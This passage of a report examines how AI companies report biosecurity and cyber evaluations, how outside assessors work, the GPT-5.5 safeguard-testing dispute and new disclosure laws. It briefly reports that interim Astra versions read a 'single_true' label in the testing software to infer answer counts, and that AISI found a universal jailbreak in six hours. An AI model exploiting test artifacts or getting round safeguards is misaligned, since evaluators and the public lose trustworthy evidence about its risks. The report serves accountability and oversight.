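The companies' reports had different gaps. For example, all three companies had used a version of the VCT, but Google gave confidence intervals without human scores, while Anthropic and OpenAI did the reverse. Combining the best example of each criterion from the three reports would at least partly satisfy 16 of 23 criteria, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another.

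None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They included no sample questions from their benchmarks, no full account of elicitation and no statement of which specific results would have overturned their conclusions.

Missing details can change what a score appears to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on the VCT, which suggested no progress. It had used an easier format in which each question has one correct option. SecureBio tested both models in the harder format it recommends, which requires picking every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report, and OpenAI used the harder format for Astra.

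The three authors who scored the reports had also helped write the standard, and some of the scoring was subjective. To limit this, two of them usually scored each test independently, all three settled disagreements, and they invited the companies to object. Because they chose reports that were among the most detailed available, the results probably make the industry as a whole look more open than it was.

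STREAM measures reporting, not the quality of the tests, so a clearly described but useless benchmark could get a full score. The first version also leaves out red teaming and human uplift studies. This omission is a growing weakness because some automated tests can no longer rule out danger. GPT-6 Astra, for example, exceeded OpenAI's thresholds on three of four tests of laboratory know-how. Companies then have to rely more on evidence that STREAM doesn't cover, such as the expert judgment Anthropic used for Mythos 5.1.

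### Secrecy and disclosure

Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. A realistic account of how a model could help with each stage of an attack would be useful to an attacker. OpenAI developed three detailed scenarios involving different pathogens and attackers to test its safeguards, and keeps them private, citing the Forum's work on information hazards. It says it showed the material to selected outsiders for feedback. Publishing test questions can also contaminate future models' training data.

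Supporters of disclosure argue that outsiders can find mistakes the company missed, and that companies have an incentive to present their products as safe. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. They don't accuse AI companies of anything similar, but argue that the industry should adopt strong reporting rules before such a failure occurs.

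The danger of misuse explains only some of the gaps. An attacker gains nothing from a confidence interval, the number of times a company ran a test or the score that would have changed its conclusion. Sample questions and elicitation methods are more sensitive, since an attacker could use a good elicitation method to draw out dangerous knowledge.

STREAM allows a company to protect sensitive details by redacting most of a sample question while still showing how complex it is. The company can also give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. Readers then have to trust the independent body instead of the company, which is an improvement if the body is competent and free to criticise.

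Some test faults are visible only in a model's transcripts, so an outsider who sees only the scores cannot find them. OpenAI disclosed one such fault in a protein-binding test, which it retired partly for that reason. Some interim versions of Astra had used a label in the testing software, which contained the phrase "single_true", to work out how many correct answers each question had.

### What outside assessors can do

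The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from August 2025, describes three purposes for bringing in outsiders:

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, by re-running tests, reviewing whether they measure the right thing or examining the reasoning that leads from the results to a decision.
- Robustness means testing the developer's safety claims by other methods, including attempts to break the safeguards.
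- Supplementation means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example in a classified field.

Assessors need different access for each purpose. They need a nearly identical model and the original prompts and scoring rules to re-run a test. They may need a version with limited safety training to look for hidden capabilities, and they need the safeguards the company will actually use if they are testing safeguards. The Forum says assessors should receive only the information they need and must show that they can protect it.

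The Forum also describes several limits on outside assessment. Few organisations have the necessary skills and security. The tests have no technical standards, so results from different assessors are hard to compare. Re-running all the tests is expensive and could expose trade secrets. Reviewers who see only documents learn how a company designed its safeguards, but not how well they work. Even expert attackers may miss a method that someone finds after release.

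Under this model, developers make the decisions with advice from outsiders. They choose when to involve outside assessors and how deeply, and the Forum presents outside assessment as a complement to internal work. The Forum's list of what makes an assessment effective includes independent judgment, but not a right for assessors to publish their findings or delay a release.

Some assessors have set stricter terms for themselves. SecureBio follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard and its own rules on independence and transparency. It has published several of its findings separately from the developers' reports and plans to keep doing so when this helps transparency.

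Independently published results can make a model look less safe than its developer's own results do. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. OpenAI later reported that the same model responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology prompts in its own test. Both results may be right, because the tests used different prompts, possibly on different versions of the model, and a response can be safe without being a refusal.

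Agreement between a company and an outside assessor is stronger evidence when they use different methods. OpenAI and SecureBio got similar scores for Astra, but both used the VCT, which SecureBio created. Their agreement confirms that OpenAI ran the test properly, but both results would be misleading if the test is a poor guide to real danger. Wide use of one organisation's tests makes companies easier to compare and also makes the whole industry depend on the quality of those tests.

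Outsiders can test closed models only as far as the developer allows, but they need less cooperation to test models whose weights anyone can download. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai rated the model's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but judged its overall capabilities similar to those of the older GPT-5.2.

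### The GPT-5.5 case

Outside testing can leave the most important question unanswered, as it did when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model was strong enough at cyberattacks that OpenAI relied on safeguards to keep ordinary users from using its dangerous abilities. The UK's AISI tested both the abilities and the safeguards.

AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around OpenAI's safeguards that works for many forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem. But AISI could not properly test the final configuration to verify that the safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

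Blocking one jailbreak doesn't show how hard it would be to find the next. AISI would have had to attack the final version again to learn whether success still took six hours or had become much harder. The Forum itself says adversarial testers need a version with representative safeguards. AISI had tested earlier safeguards, so its results gave the public little evidence about the ones OpenAI released.

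Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, described this as a company "grading its own homework". He objected that outside testers couldn't verify the new safeguards, that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to the testers, and that companies alone decide what to release. He thought the same problem would arise if Anthropic released a similar model. He didn't claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, and he acknowledged that the safeguards might work and that OpenAI also monitors users and bans suspicious accounts.

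OpenAI replied that its external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. This is better evidence than an internal test alone, but OpenAI organised the campaigns and reported the result. Rating a jailbreak as "high-severity" also requires judgment, and the Forum's new severity scale for safeguard failures has yet to be tested for agreement between raters.

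The Forum argues that internal teams know their models best and that too few outside organisations could do the work. Companies can also point to cases where they assessed their own models harshly. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the day before, and said that transparency was important. It later placed the model in its highest cyber category.

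These disclosures are good evidence that self-assessment doesn't always produce a convenient answer for the company, but weaker evidence about safeguards. A company that reports a dangerous capability can still release the model if it judges its own safeguards to be good enough, and AISI couldn't check that judgment for GPT-5.5.

### Legal and voluntary duties

Companies now have some legal duties to disclose their methods. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for the rules that apply to it, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice.

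California's law requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require them to use any. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives readers more reason to trust what companies publish. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in 2027.

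In Europe, the AI Act is binding, while the code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with it. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, but the Forum's other five members signed. The code goes further on outside testing than California's law does. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, or they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. Since the Forum says few organisations can do this work, the exemption for failed searches could matter.

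California's law requires developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". It doesn't name the Forum or make its methods compulsory. A company could cite the Forum's reports as evidence of consensus, but the reports describe a range of practices and would be difficult for a regulator to enforce. The EU code's comparison with a safe reference model resembles the Forum's relative capability assessment, but the code sets its own conditions for the comparison.

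The Forum's work has a more direct influence through the companies' own documents, which the companies can change themselves. For example, Google's current framework links to the Forum's technical reports, and OpenAI cites the Forum when explaining what it withholds.

In the United States, companies made further voluntary commitments in a September 2026 accord with the White House, and deadlines were set later. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Two Forum members, Amazon and Microsoft, are not among them. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may begin work before anyone has settled what they should check or whether the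 Forum's methods will be accepted.
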